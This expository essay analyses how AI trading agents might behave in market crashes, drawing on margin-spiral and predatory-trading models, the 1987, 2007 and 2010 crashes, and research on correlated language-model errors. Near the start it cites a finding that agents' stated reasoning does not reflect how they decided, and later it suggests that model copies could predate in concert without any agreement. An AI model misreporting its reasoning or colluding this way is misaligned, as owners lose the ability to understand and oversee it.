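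Robinhood's agentic accounts hold about $250 million. That might support the price of one small company, but it could not stop a fall in the whole US market, however well the agents coordinated. The agents' speed is also useful only if their shared valuation is right.

### Agents that trade for retail owners

AI trading agents, like hedge funds, trade money that belongs to someone else. Somebody who connects an agent to a brokerage account may understand its trades no better than a pension fund understands its hedge fund's. The agent can write out its reasons, but that may not help the owner tell bad luck from bad judgment. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Na and colleagues, which found that the reasoning language-model trading agents state does not reliably reflect how they reached their decisions.

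Owners can also leave quickly. A hedge fund may make its clients wait a year to withdraw their money, whereas a retail owner can usually switch an agent off almost immediately. We don't know how many would do so after a loss, which would determine a, the sensitivity of an agent's capital to its past returns. Some owners may instead add part of their salary every month regardless of the agent's results. Shleifer and Vishny note that enough capital that doesn't depend on past returns can offset the effect of the withdrawals.

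In Shleifer and Vishny's account, clients withdraw after a loss because arbitrageurs differ in ability and the loss may be a sign of low ability. If thousands of agents run on the same model and all lose 10%, an owner has little reason to think their agent is worse than the others, which could keep owners from withdrawing. But the losses may also make owners doubt the model itself, which would give them all the same reason to withdraw.

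The assumption that arbitrageurs are few and specialized carries over least well to AI agents. Shleifer and Vishny contrast their model with an older one, in which very many small traders each take a tiny position against every mispricing. No position is large enough to ruin its owner, so losses don't force anyone out. They reject the older model because millions of small traders typically lack the necessary knowledge. AI agents could supply some of that knowledge cheaply, and they could search thousands of shares instead of one part of the market. For this to bring in buyers, though, the agents would have to put only a little of their owners' money into each trade, and some would need to have money left when prices were lowest.

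Arbitrage capital can leave even when its owners are patient, because a risk rule can force sales just as client withdrawals do. The numerical example shows this if the agents follow Kohli's rule of halving a position after a 15% loss and their owners never withdraw anything (a = 1). With S₂ at 0.40, the price is 0.77, a loss of just over 14%, and the agents keep their holdings. With S₂ at 0.41, the loss passes 15%, every agent sells half its position, and the price drops to about 0.66. A shock that is $10 million larger thus lowers the price by more than $100 million. Even at 0.40, a brief dip can trigger the rule. The sales then push the price to about 0.68, a loss of 25%, and the agents do not buy back what they sold.

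## How losses and margin calls feed on each other

Many of the traders best placed to buy in a crash fund their positions partly with borrowed money, and their lenders can force them to sell even if no client withdraws anything. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, explain how these sales can lead to more sales. The margin that lenders demand limits how much leveraged traders can hold. Lenders base the margin on volatility, which in turn depends on how much those traders can hold.

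### From a 5% fall to a forced sale

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's slides, *Market & Funding Liquidity*, start from a trader who buys $100 of shares with $90 of borrowed money and $10 of its own, a margin of 10%. Suppose the shares fall to $95. The trader still owes $90, so its capital has halved to $5. At a 10% margin, $5 supports only $50 of shares, and the trader must sell $45 worth. The general rule is

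forced sale = value of the holding − (capital ÷ margin).

The lender may also respond to the fall by raising the margin to 20%. The $5 then supports only $25 of shares, so the trader must sell $70 worth, almost three-quarters of what it owns.

Both figures assume that the trader can sell at the $95 price. If selling $45 of shares pushes the price down another 2%, the remaining $50 of shares loses $1. That leaves $4 of capital, enough for $40 of shares, so the trader has to sell $9 more. If later sales move the price by the same amount per dollar sold, the next sale is only $1.44 and the selling soon becomes negligible. In a thinner market, the first sale might push the price down 10%. The remaining shares would then lose $5, and the trader would have no capital left.

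Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this sequence of losses and sales a loss spiral. In a margin spiral, sales raise volatility, lenders raise margins, and traders have to sell again. When the two happen together, the price falls by more than the sum of their separate effects.

### How the price can jump

In the economic model behind these spirals, customers want to sell now, speculators buy from them and hold the assets until other customers arrive, and lenders finance the speculators. The margin on each asset is the number of shares a speculator holds times the margin per share. The funding constraint is that the speculator's total margin across all assets can't exceed its capital.

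Lenders set the margin so that a loss will exceed it only 1% of the time. They don't know the fundamental value, so they judge the risk from the latest price change. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, the margin per share is roughly

2.33 × (10 + 0.3 × size of the latest price change).

In the example, bad news lowers a share's fundamental value from $130 to $120 just as customers want to sell 30 shares. The speculators have $900. At $120, the margin is about $30 a share, so they can just afford all 30 shares and the price can stay there. But the same news and capital can also produce a price of about $94. At that price, the margin is about $38 a share, and the speculators can afford only about 24 shares. The customers keep the other six because the price is so low.

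Now suppose the speculators lose $150 on some other business. Their remaining $750 supports only 25 shares at $120, which rules out that price and leaves only the illiquid outcome. At some level of capital between $900 and $750, a tiny further loss makes the price jump.

It jumps because a lower price leaves the speculators shorter of money. With 30 shares, each $1 fall in the price adds about $21 to the total margin they need. The lower price also persuades customers to sell about a quarter of a share less, which saves the speculators only about $7. The market is stable only if, for each $1 fall in the price,

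margin saved because customers sell less > extra margin on shares held + loss on shares already owned.

The speculators in the example start with no shares, so the last term is zero. If they had already owned 10 shares, every $1 fall in the price would have cost them another $10.

The fall ends near $94 because lenders begin to suspect that such a large drop came partly from forced selling. They expect a rebound, so they ask for less margin than the formula implies. Lenders who knew the fundamental value would do this from the start. On a share worth $120 but priced at $110, they would ask for only about $20, since the expected $10 gain protects them. The margin spiral therefore depends on lenders mistaking forced selling for bad news. A loss spiral can happen even with well-informed lenders if speculators already own enough shares.

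The conditions for both spirals were present in the 1987 crash. Brunnermeier and Pedersen report that margins on futures contracts rose from $5,000 to $15,000 that October, and that one New York bank raised its margin for some borrowers from 20% to 25%. By the close on 19 October, thirteen of the New York Stock Exchange's specialist units, the market makers assigned to particular shares, had no buying power. These facts fit the theory, but we can't tell from them how much the spirals added to the fall in prices.

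Preparing for higher margins may not be enough if other traders with the same positions haven't prepared. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) expected margins on some mortgage securities to rise from 2% to 10% in a crisis, and it had negotiated loans with margins fixed for several weeks. But firms with similar strategies faced higher margins in 1998. As losses and margin calls fed on each other, LTCM could no longer fund its positions, and fourteen banks took it over.

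### Why many assets fall at once

A speculator puts its capital wherever a dollar earns the most. For every asset that speculators are buying, then, the model implies that

price discount = margin per share × expected profit per dollar of capital.

Suppose capital is so scarce that speculators earn 20 cents on each dollar of margin. A share with a $10 margin then sells for $2 below its fundamental value, and one with a $40 margin sells for $8 below. If either discount were smaller, speculators would move their money to the other share. If they lose money in one market, capital becomes scarcer, and the profit per dollar might rise to 30 cents. The discounts would then grow to $3 and $12, although nothing has happened to either company.

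Riskier assets fall further because they have higher margins. All these markets also jump to the illiquid state together, because speculators who could still afford to keep one asset at its fundamental value would shift some of that money to the others. In support, Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite Coughenour and Saad's 2004 study of specialist firms in New York, in which the liquidity of shares handled by the same firm moved together more closely than that of other shares, especially if the firm had little capital.

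The 2008 crisis is a more dramatic but less precise example. Brunnermeier's *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* contrasts several hundred billion dollars of bad mortgage loans with the $8 trillion that US stocks lost in a year. Stock prices also fell because investors expected a recession, so the difference does not measure the spiral's effect.

### Risk limits that everyone shares

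A firm's own risk limit can do the same damage as a lender. Many financial firms limit their value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, model firms whose value-at-risk may not exceed their capital. Their maximum leverage is then

assets ÷ capital = 1 ÷ value-at-risk per dollar of assets.

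If value-at-risk is 10 cents per dollar of assets, a firm can hold assets worth ten times its capital. If volatility doubles, value-at-risk rises to 20 cents and the firm can hold only five times its capital. These figures match the two margins in the $100 example, so the value-at-risk limit would force the same $70 sale even if the lender did not raise the margin.

The firms in this model are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit. But when their capital is low, a lower price makes them sell, as if they had all become afraid of risk at once. They sell every risky asset they own, which makes the prices of unrelated assets move together. When their capital is high, the same rule leads them to buy enough to keep volatility below the level that outside shocks alone would cause.

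Danielsson and colleagues find that these effects strengthen as firms' behavior and beliefs become more alike. Firms with different limits would reach them at different times, so some could still buy while others had to sell. A uniform limit removes many of those buyers at the same time.

Two simulation studies support the argument. *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) found that prices were lower on average and more volatile with a value-at-risk limit than without one. *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability* (2017) found cycles in which enough traders hit their limits together to push others over theirs. These cycles were more likely when traders estimated volatility from a short recent period. Using a short period is sensible for one trader, because the estimate reacts quickly to a crash, but it is dangerous when every trader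 does it.

A value-at-risk limit that worsens a crash may still have kept firms from taking on even more risk beforehand. Danielsson and colleagues also mention an earlier model in which such a limit reduces free-riding, where firms ignore some of the harm that their risk-taking does to others.

### Selling before the distressed trader has finished

Some traders have capital to spare in a crash. In *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005), these traders first sell alongside a distressed trader and only buy later.

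In the paper's example, two large traders each own eight shares and can hold up to ten. The price is $116, and it falls by $1 for every share they sell. One of them gets into trouble and must sell all eight, and the other knows it. If the second trader did nothing, the price would fall to $108. Instead it sells its own eight shares at the same time, which drives the price to $100. It then buys ten, and the price recovers to $110. The second trader has sold eight shares at an average of $108 and bought eight back at an average of $104, a profit of $32. The distressed trader receives $32 less than it would have by selling alone.

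Competition makes this less profitable, because each predator wants to buy back before the others do. With two predators and one distressed trader, the paper's formulas give a low of $110 and then a recovery to a final price of about $113.33. If the same total holdings are split among 18 predators and nine distressed traders, the price drops only about 26 cents below its final level.

Enough spare capacity would end predation altogether. If the three traders in the first of those cases each used less than half of their capacity, the two healthy ones would start buying immediately and the price would rise. But traders have little reason to hold back that much. If there is a 10% chance that one of the three will get into trouble, and that trader does not have to disclose its position, the model predicts that each will use about 97% of its capacity. Idle capital earns nothing in normal times,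 so traders profit from holding it only if crises with too few buyers sometimes occur.

Direct evidence of predation is hard to get. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite a 2002 study by Cai, which found that floor traders in Chicago exploited what they knew about LTCM's positions in bond futures. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the losses on a common stock-picking strategy in August 2007 with the price path that the predation model predicts, a fall followed by a rebound. Forced selling could also produce that path without any predators.

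Predatory traders could exploit AI trading agents that use a published risk rule. Brunnermeier and Pedersen warn against rigid risk strategies that other traders know, and anyone can read the rules in popular open-source trading code. Agents could also be the predators. Thousands of independent agents would compete to buy back early, which would limit the overshoot. Copies of one model that all waited for the same moment would act more like a single large predator, even without an agreement.

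### Runs among AI systems

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) study AI with a simpler model that has no margins or prices. Each institution decides whether to stay in the market or run, and running becomes more attractive when others run.

When institutions use the same data, it can help each of them predict what the others will do. Suppose an institution earns $1 million by staying if the others stay, loses $4 million by staying if they run, and earns nothing by running. It should stay only if it thinks the chance of a run is below 20%. If its AI system detects a warning in the shared data, the institution can assume that the other systems have detected it too. It then has to consider how the others will respond as well as how serious the warning is. If the shared data is reassuring, each institution can be more confident that the others will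 stay.

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI can help the financial system absorb minor shocks but makes serious crises faster and more severe. This conclusion depends on institutions having common data and a strong reason to copy each other. Their model has no price, so a large discount can't bring anyone back into the market. The model is therefore a better guide to how quickly sellers might leave than to whether buyers would appear.

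Market makers may also be slow to return. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a threshold at which market making collapses and a hysteresis band, a range of conditions in which the market works only if market making has not already collapsed. Returning to the conditions just before the collapse therefore may not revive market making.

### What an AI agent can do with a contrarian view

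Suppose three AI agents each own $100 of shares and have different amounts of debt. The shares fall 5%, and all three conclude that the shares are now very cheap.

| Capital before the fall | Capital after | If the margin stays at 10% | If the margin rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | Must sell $45 | Must sell $70 |
| $20 | $15 | Can buy $55 | Must sell $20 |
| $30 | $25 | Can buy $155 | Can buy $30 |

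The first agent has to sell no matter how good its judgment is. The second would buy under the old margin requirement but has to sell under the new one. To avoid selling in either case, an agent needs at least $24 of capital before the fall, more than twice what its lender originally required.

The formula for a forced sale doesn't include the agent's valuation, so agents with the same leverage and the same margin must sell together even if their models come from different developers. Kohli likewise attributes market-wide selling to shared automation rather than shared views. Using different models could still help indirectly, by leading agents to buy different assets or borrow less before the crash.

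Better judgment might be more useful to the lenders. If AI helped them recognize forced selling, they could lower margins when prices were too low, as the well-informed lenders in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model do. But a lender would have to trust that judgment while prices were still falling, and if many lenders made the same mistake, they would all have too little protection against losses.

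The spirals don't apply to every agent. If speculators have plenty of spare capital, a small loss doesn't affect what they can buy, and in the model the price stays at fundamental value. The spirals also don't force a retail account to sell if it has no debt and no loss rule. When its $100 of shares falls to $95, its agent can keep them, but can't buy more without cash.

Adding a risk rule can force even this account, which has borrowed nothing, to sell. If it was fully invested under a volatility target and measured volatility then doubled, it would have to sell $47.50 of shares. That is slightly more than the first agent in the table must sell when its margin stays at 10%.

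## What earlier algorithmic traders did in crashes

Portfolio insurance, a set of rules that forced a fund to sell shares after prices fell, was common in the US stock market in October 1987. A computer model set how much of a client's money, usually a pension fund's, should be in shares at each level of the market. Automated traders with strategies similar to each other's also took heavy losses in August 2007 and were active in the Flash Crash of May 2010. None of these traders used language models, but their trades show who sold, who bought and how long the buyers kept buying.

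### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The typical portfolio insurance model required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), an official inquiry chaired by Nicholas Brady. Portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion, so a 10% fall required sales of at least $12 billion. Most insurers sold stock index futures, which were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares. Arbitrageurs then bought the underpriced futures and sold shares, which spread the selling to the stock exchange.

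Poor trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers started the fall on Wednesday 14 October.

| Date | Change in the Dow Jones index | Futures sold by portfolio insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 points | $0.5 billion |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 points | $1.0 billion |
| Friday 16 October | −108 points | $2.1 billion |
| Monday 19 October | −508 points | $4.0 billion |

By Friday evening the insurers had sold less than $4 billion of the $12 billion their models required, so they started Monday with a backlog. Over the weekend, one adviser told its client to sell 70% of its remaining shares. On Monday, three insurers also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly, and the Dow lost nearly 23%. The Task Force estimates that the models required $20 billion to $30 billion of sales within a few days, far more than the insurers made.

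Other traders could see the backlog too. The Task Force describes hedge funds and investment banks that sold ahead of the insurers, hoping to buy back at lower prices, much as traders do in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model of predatory trading. On the Friday, such traders sold $1.4 billion of shares and bought $1.1 billion. Those totals are consistent with predatory trading, but they don't prove what the traders intended.

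On Monday, professional market makers bought only about $700 million more than they sold, while portfolio insurers sold almost $6 billion. The New York Stock Exchange's specialists accounted for $486 million of those net purchases, and market makers in index futures for $221 million. The specialists bought heavily in the first hour and a half. But in a sample of 50 large companies, 30% of specialists sold more than they bought that day, and by mid-afternoon the futures market makers were no longer net buyers. Some had run out of money, and others saw no point in spending what they had left against so much selling.

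Prices in the last hours of Monday were far below where they soon settled. S&P 500 futures fell about 17% in the final two hours, regained all of it early on Tuesday, and then fell 25% before the exchange halted trading. The Dow later settled between 1,900 and 2,000, at least 9% above Monday's close. But it had lost 769 points over the four days and regained only a fifth to a third of them, so a brief shortage of buyers does not explain most of the fall.

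Some of the buyers who ended the fall were large companies with no connection to the market's usual professionals. On Tuesday afternoon a series of them announced that they would buy back their own shares, and by evening the announced programs totaled more than $6 billion. The Task Force credits them with turning the market at around 2 p.m. These companies had money to spend and a view of what their shares were worth, and no formula required them to sell after a loss.

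The insurers had planned on finding buyers whenever they needed them. The Task Force calls this an "illusion of liquidity", because a market that could absorb one investor's sales could not absorb the combined sales when "everyone showed up on the same side of the market at once".

### How modest sales could cause a large fall

Leland and Rubinstein, two academics closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out in 1988 that the insurers' sales on 19 October, though large in dollars, came to only 0.2% of the value of all US shares. They asked how selling one share in 500 could lower the market by 20%. The US futures regulator rejected the theory that portfolio insurance and arbitrage fed a downward spiral, and attributed the gap between futures and share prices to a general fall in what investors would pay (CFTC 1988).

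Gennotte and Leland (1990) offer an answer to Leland's question in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, which models a market where investors learn from prices. Suppose a share drops from $100 to $95. Investors who knew that its value hadn't changed would buy more, but those who don't know can't rule out that the sellers have bad news, so they lower their estimate of the share's value and buy little. Meanwhile, the portfolio insurers sell more because the price has dropped.

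If there are enough portfolio insurers, a lower price reduces the total demand for shares instead of raising it. Krause's lecture slides, *Hedging and market crashes*, show this as a demand curve that bends backward. After a small loss of demand, there may be no price near $100 at which buyers want all the shares on offer, so the price jumps to a much lower level. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's margin spiral produces a similar jump because buyers lack money, whereas buyers in Gennotte and Leland's model lack information about why others are selling.

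*Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* (Jacobs, 1997) reports that, in the model, prices can fall 30% if 5% of the market is under portfolio insurance and no other investor knows about it. If all investors know what the insurers intend to do, prices fall 1%. In 1987 the insured share was lower, at roughly 2% to 3% of the market, and investors knew something about it, since some had openly discussed the danger. The 30% figure therefore shows what is possible under an extreme assumption and is not an estimate of what happened.

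Investors may have misread the insurers' purchases as well as their sales. Portfolio insurers buy when prices rise, and they bought heavily earlier in 1987. *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987* (Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer, 1992) presents a model in which other investors mistake such purchases for a sign of good news and bid prices too high. Once they learn how much of the buying was automatic, prices fall and stay down. This would help explain why the Dow regained so little of its loss.

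Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, question whether the sales were small. They argue that time in a market should be measured by the pace of its trading, which is about 225 times faster for the whole stock market than for a typical less liquid share. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5% of the volume in one share every day for 225 days. They fitted their formula to about 400,000 large orders in individual US shares between 2001 and 2005 and applied it to the sales of 1987. It predicts a fall of 17%, while the usual rule of thumb predicts 0.6%. The actual fall, by their measure, was 32%.

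The 17% is a rough figure because it applies evidence from orders in single shares to the whole market fourteen years earlier. If it is about right, forced selling explains around half of the crash. Bad news and buyers who held back could both have contributed to the rest.

### August 2007: separate models, similar holdings

Portfolio insurers used much the same formula, but quantitative hedge funds design their own models and keep them secret. Many of these funds buy the shares their model ranks highly and sell short those it ranks poorly, in roughly equal amounts, so that a general rise or fall in the market should barely affect them.

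In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) collects the press reports. A Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, the largest fund at Tykhe Capital had lost about 20%, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in one week. Renaissance Technologies, which had one of the best records in the industry, reported that a key fund had lost 8.7%.

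Khandani and Lo propose that one or more large portfolios had to be closed quickly, perhaps because their owner faced losses or a margin call in an unrelated market. Closing such a portfolio means selling the highly ranked shares and buying back the poorly ranked ones. Other funds with similar holdings then lost money on both sides and cut their own positions, which set off a loss spiral.

No outsider could see the funds' holdings, so Khandani and Lo had to infer the selling. They simulated five portfolios based on well-known ways of ranking shares. Three favored companies that looked cheap relative to their book value, earnings or cash flow, and two favored companies whose prices or earnings had been rising. The three "cheap" portfolios declined steadily through July 2007, which suggests that somebody was already selling such shares. Khandani and Lo also measured returns every five minutes,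 using about 805 million trades between July and September. These returns point to a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and another from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August.

Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple market-making strategy that buys shares that have just fallen and sells those that have just risen. It made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost money during it, because falling shares kept falling. Within that week, the strategy did better the longer it held its positions. They conclude that market makers with short horizons withdrew capital from 8 August, just when buyers who could wait stood to earn the most.

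The funds' strategies rebounded strongly on Friday 10 August. A fund that cut its positions on Thursday had taken the losses and missed part of the recovery. The quick reversal is good evidence for forced selling, since bad news about hundreds of companies would hardly have vanished within a week. But the reversal doesn't show who sold first or how much they sold. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence". Kyle and Obizhaeva leave the episode out of their study because nobody has data on the size of the sales.

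### High-frequency traders on 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash is much better documented. It began in E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 index. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, and used an algorithm that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If volume doubled only because fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 3,600, even though no new buyer had arrived.

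The US regulators' joint report, as quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, and by FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, gives this sequence:

| New York time | Events in E-mini futures |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
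| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts. The price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders buy and sell over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other. Their holdings rise by only about 200. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the depth that morning. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to its level before the fall. |

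For fifteen seconds, similar fast traders traded with one another in enormous volume. This did not help the mutual fund, because each trader immediately resold the contracts it bought, and as a group they absorbed almost none of the selling.

Kirilenko and colleagues had the record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that traded often but never held much, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for 34% of volume in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day of the crash. Their combined holding never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. While prices were falling, investors reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. The high-frequency traders could have absorbed at most about an eighth of that difference.

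Most of it went to traders who bought the futures and probably sold the matching shares at the same time. Their trades spread the fall to the stock market, as arbitrageurs' trades had in 1987. Falling share prices then set off many retail investors' stop-loss orders. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier.

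The high-frequency traders traded as they usually did when prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the changes in their holdings with the changes in price, second by second, and found no significant difference between the crash and the three days before. Even on those earlier days, they weren't patient buyers. They made 34% of the sales that hit existing bids, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid dropped, so they were especially active in using up the last orders at a price. The slower market makers tended to buy as prices fell, but they never held more than 1,500 contracts between them, and their pattern changed during the crash.

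It is harder to say whether the high-frequency traders made the fall worse. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded that these traders didn't trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling worsened it. The final version reports that their trading pattern stayed the same. Both can be true, since a habit of selling quickly after a small loss may be harmless on a calm day but add to a fall when a very large seller is present.

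The size of the mutual fund's order doesn't explain the crash by itself. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts that the order would lower prices by 0.6%, but prices fell 5.1%. They suggest that the speed of the selling magnified its effect. The recovery also suggests that timing mattered. During the five-second pause, traders could enter orders but not trade, and prices steadied as soon as trading resumed. After 2010, US regulators extended this kind of pause to individual shares.

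### Correlated algorithms in ordinary markets

Crashes are a biased sample because researchers rarely investigate days when similar algorithms did no harm. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud et al., 2014) examined several years of trading on a large currency platform whose records distinguish computers from people. Computers traded with each other less often than they would have under random matching, which suggests that their strategies were less varied than people's and that they tended to be on the same side of the market. Yet the study found no clear evidence that algorithmic trading made exchange rates more volatile.

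One plausible reason is that people were still there to trade with. The currency data therefore don't show what would happen if the algorithms' usual counterparties used the same algorithms or faced the same loss limits.

Whether high-frequency traders supplied liquidity also depended on how many shares moved at once. *High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard et al., 2018) studied the most extreme short-term price changes of shares on the Nasdaq exchange. When a single share moved sharply, high-frequency traders on balance supplied liquidity to everyone else. When several shares moved sharply at the same time, as happens in a broad crash, they took more liquidity than they supplied. This fits Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, in which speculators fund all their positions from the same limited capital.

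Someone who does buy in such conditions can expect a high return. In *Evaporating Liquidity*, Nagel (2012) estimated the returns to providing liquidity by measuring the profit from buying shares that had recently fallen and selling short those that had recently risen. The expected profit rose steeply with the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, and was very high during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Competition would have kept the profit down if capital had flowed freely to these trades. The rise in profit therefore suggests that buyers were scarce, although some extra profit is fair payment for the higher risk, as in Grossman and Miller's formula.

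Khandani and Lo's simulated market maker followed much the same strategy as Nagel's but lost money in the week of 6 August. Traders could earn the return Nagel measured only if they were still in the market when prices reversed.

### From formulas to language models

Portfolio insurance, like an AI agent's volatility target or stop-loss limit, made its users sell regardless of what they thought shares were worth. The 1987 crash shows how large such sales can become. The losses of 2007 show that separately built models can lead to similar holdings, so giving each agent its own strategy may not prevent them from losing money at the same time.

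Gennotte and Leland's model also suggests that potential buyers would benefit from knowing that a sale is automatic. Portfolio insurers could have announced their sales in advance, an idea known as sunshine trading. Jacobs reports the objection that other traders would then sell before them. Published code already reveals some of the rules AI agents trade by, but not how much money is traded under them.

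The evidence on speed applies less well to language-model agents. High-frequency traders act within thousandths of a second, while an agent that has to write out its reasoning needs at least several seconds. Language-model agents are therefore unlikely either to repeat the frantic trading of 2:45 p.m. or to supply bids during those fifteen seconds. The episode took 36 minutes from the first sale to the recovery, so an agent that checks prices every minute could have bought near the bottom, while one that checks every few hours would have missed it.

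A retail account without debt also differs from the 16 high-frequency traders, which kept small positions and usually ended the day with almost none, and from the hedge funds of 2007, which used borrowed money. It has more in common with the companies that bought back their own shares in 1987, but it is far smaller. Portfolio insurers sold almost $6 billion of shares and futures on 19 October 1987, about 24 times the total held in Robinhood's agentic accounts in October 2026.

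The older programs followed narrow rules. A portfolio insurance formula used the level of the market to calculate how many futures to sell, and the selling algorithm of 2010 ignored price entirely. Neither estimated what the shares were worth, so neither could respond to a 20% discount by buying. An agent that runs on a language model can read the news, find no reason for the fall and conclude that shares have become cheap. If it has cash and no rule forces it to sell, whether it buys depends on that judgment, and thousands of other agents may be relying on the same judgment.

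## How alike the judgments of AI models are

Agents that rely on the same or similar models may all spot a bargain or all miss it. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list model uniformity as one of five features of AI that could amplify risks in the financial system.

Some groups of trading agents already run on a single model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026. Users could write their own strategies, but every agent ran on Qwen3-235B.

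### How many independent opinions a crowd contains

Suppose N agents each estimate what a share is worth, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of the N estimates also has an error. To find its variance, add up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances (each r × σ²), then divide by N²:

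variance of the average error = σ² × (1 − r) ÷ N + σ² × r.

The part divided by N shrinks as more agents join, but the total cannot fall below the other part, σ² × r.

If the errors were unrelated, the variance would be σ² ÷ N. Comparing the two expressions gives the effective number of independent traders, which is how many unrelated agents would produce an equally accurate average:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r).

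| Correlation r | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If 100 agents value a share worth $100 and their estimates are typically off by $10 (one standard deviation), the average estimate is typically off by only $1 when their errors are unrelated, but by about $7 when r is 0.5. In the earlier example of a fund selling to 100 free agents, the price was only 50 cents below their average valuation, so a shared error of about $7 would matter far more than the discount.

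Correlation also makes the number of willing buyers vary more. Suppose the price is $95, each agent is willing to buy if its own estimate is higher, and the errors follow a bell curve. On average, 69 of the 100 agents are willing, whatever the correlation. If the errors are unrelated, fewer than 61 are willing about one time in 20. If r is 0.5, about 17 or fewer are willing one time in 20, and nearly all 100 are willing equally often.

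### Where shared priors come from

Models train on the overlapping public text in the first stage, when they learn to predict the next word. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how similar models are after this stage and after later ones. They used questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and checked whether models failed on the same ones. The error correlation was 0.36 for copies of a small Llama model with no further training and averaged 0.40 for finished models from four different developers. They think knowledge common to all such models explains the second figure, but they didn't vary the training text to test this.

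Tuning to human preferences is the best-tested cause of similar judgments. After initial training, developers usually train a model on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. This pushes the model towards the most favored kind of answer, so copies that might have answered differently converge on one answer. Begin and colleagues compared two sizes of the open model Tulu 3 before and after this step. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. In another pair of models, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, though the untuned model did little better than guessing.

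These comparisons are all between copies of the same model, so they show that preference tuning makes copies more alike, but not that it makes different developers' models more alike.

The copies' similarity also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy barely changed.

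Distillation, or training one model on another's output, could pass mistakes from one developer's models to another's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two. McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, found that the correlation between the stock predictions of DeepSeek and GPT had a median of 1.0 but was as low as 0.13 in some cases. McClellan also mentions allegations that DeepSeek's developer trained it on GPT's output. Neither study tested the effect of distillation, which would require training the same model with and without another model's output.

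Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* tested how shared news affects trading agents. The agents received the same cryptocurrency prices and fixed risk limits, and could not communicate. Only the fraction of retrieved documents they had in common varied. The average correlation between their actions rose from 0.04 when they shared no documents to 0.41 when they shared all of them. The low correlation without shared documents suggests that identical prices alone did little to make the agents act alike. Average profits did not consistently improve as the agents shared more documents.

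Shared prompts seem to have a similar effect. According to Wang and Saxena, a 2026 stress test by Apte found that shared prompts concentrated the actions of language-model trading agents. Ren and colleagues describe another simulation in which similar prompts produced correlated behavior.

Many agents share their inputs. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs and found that all read past prices, 14 read news and 12 read company filings. Twelve ran on models from the GPT-4 family. Agents that run on different models may still use the same models for research. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), agents from four model families delegated research to a common set of models, and one of these, GPT-5.5, did about 60% of the recorded work.

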